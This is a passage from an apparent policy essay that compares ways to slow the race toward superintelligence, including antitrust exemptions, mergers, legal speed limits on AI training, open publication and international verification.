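An antitrust exemption is the lightest measure aimed at commercial rivalry, but it would only allow labs to agree on a slower pace, not require them to. If an agreement would reduce the hurry by 45 units, as much as a merger would, and an exemption gave the labs a 50% chance of reaching an agreement, the expected reduction would be 22.5 units. A merger would probably need a much broader exemption, because the law strongly discourages monopolies.

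A common speed limit set by law would also bind labs that did not want to agree to one. Forethought suggests that labs could be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Amodei proposes another version, a waiting period before labs use new models in AI research. Labs could still compete on price and service, but they would have less reason to rush when a competitor made progress, because the competitor would face the same limit.

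Such a limit could remove much of the same commercial pressure as a merger. It would be less likely to alarm China, since it would not put all the American chips into a state programme. It would also leave several independent labs that could check one another's work. Its main weakness is that labs might cheat, because a lab has more reason to hide new capabilities from a competitor than from its own managers. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if outside evaluators cannot tell what the labs are doing.

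Neither measure would do much to reduce fear of China unless China accepted limits too. A joint project is one way to arrange those limits, but AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite, a plan in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Publication would weaken both commercial and geopolitical reasons to hurry, because a lab would gain less from a discovery if its rivals could read about it.

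Both this plan and MAGIC would need reliable ways to detect secret training. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power can work forever, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. But if governments could verify a worldwide ban well enough for MAGIC, they could probably also verify a common limit on separate labs. The main use of a shared laboratory would then be to give countries a share of the benefits, and so a reason to accept the limit.

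Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if governments can't agree on limits. This research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But it would not give either country a reason to slow down, and it could weaken the case for waiting if it made fast development seem safer.
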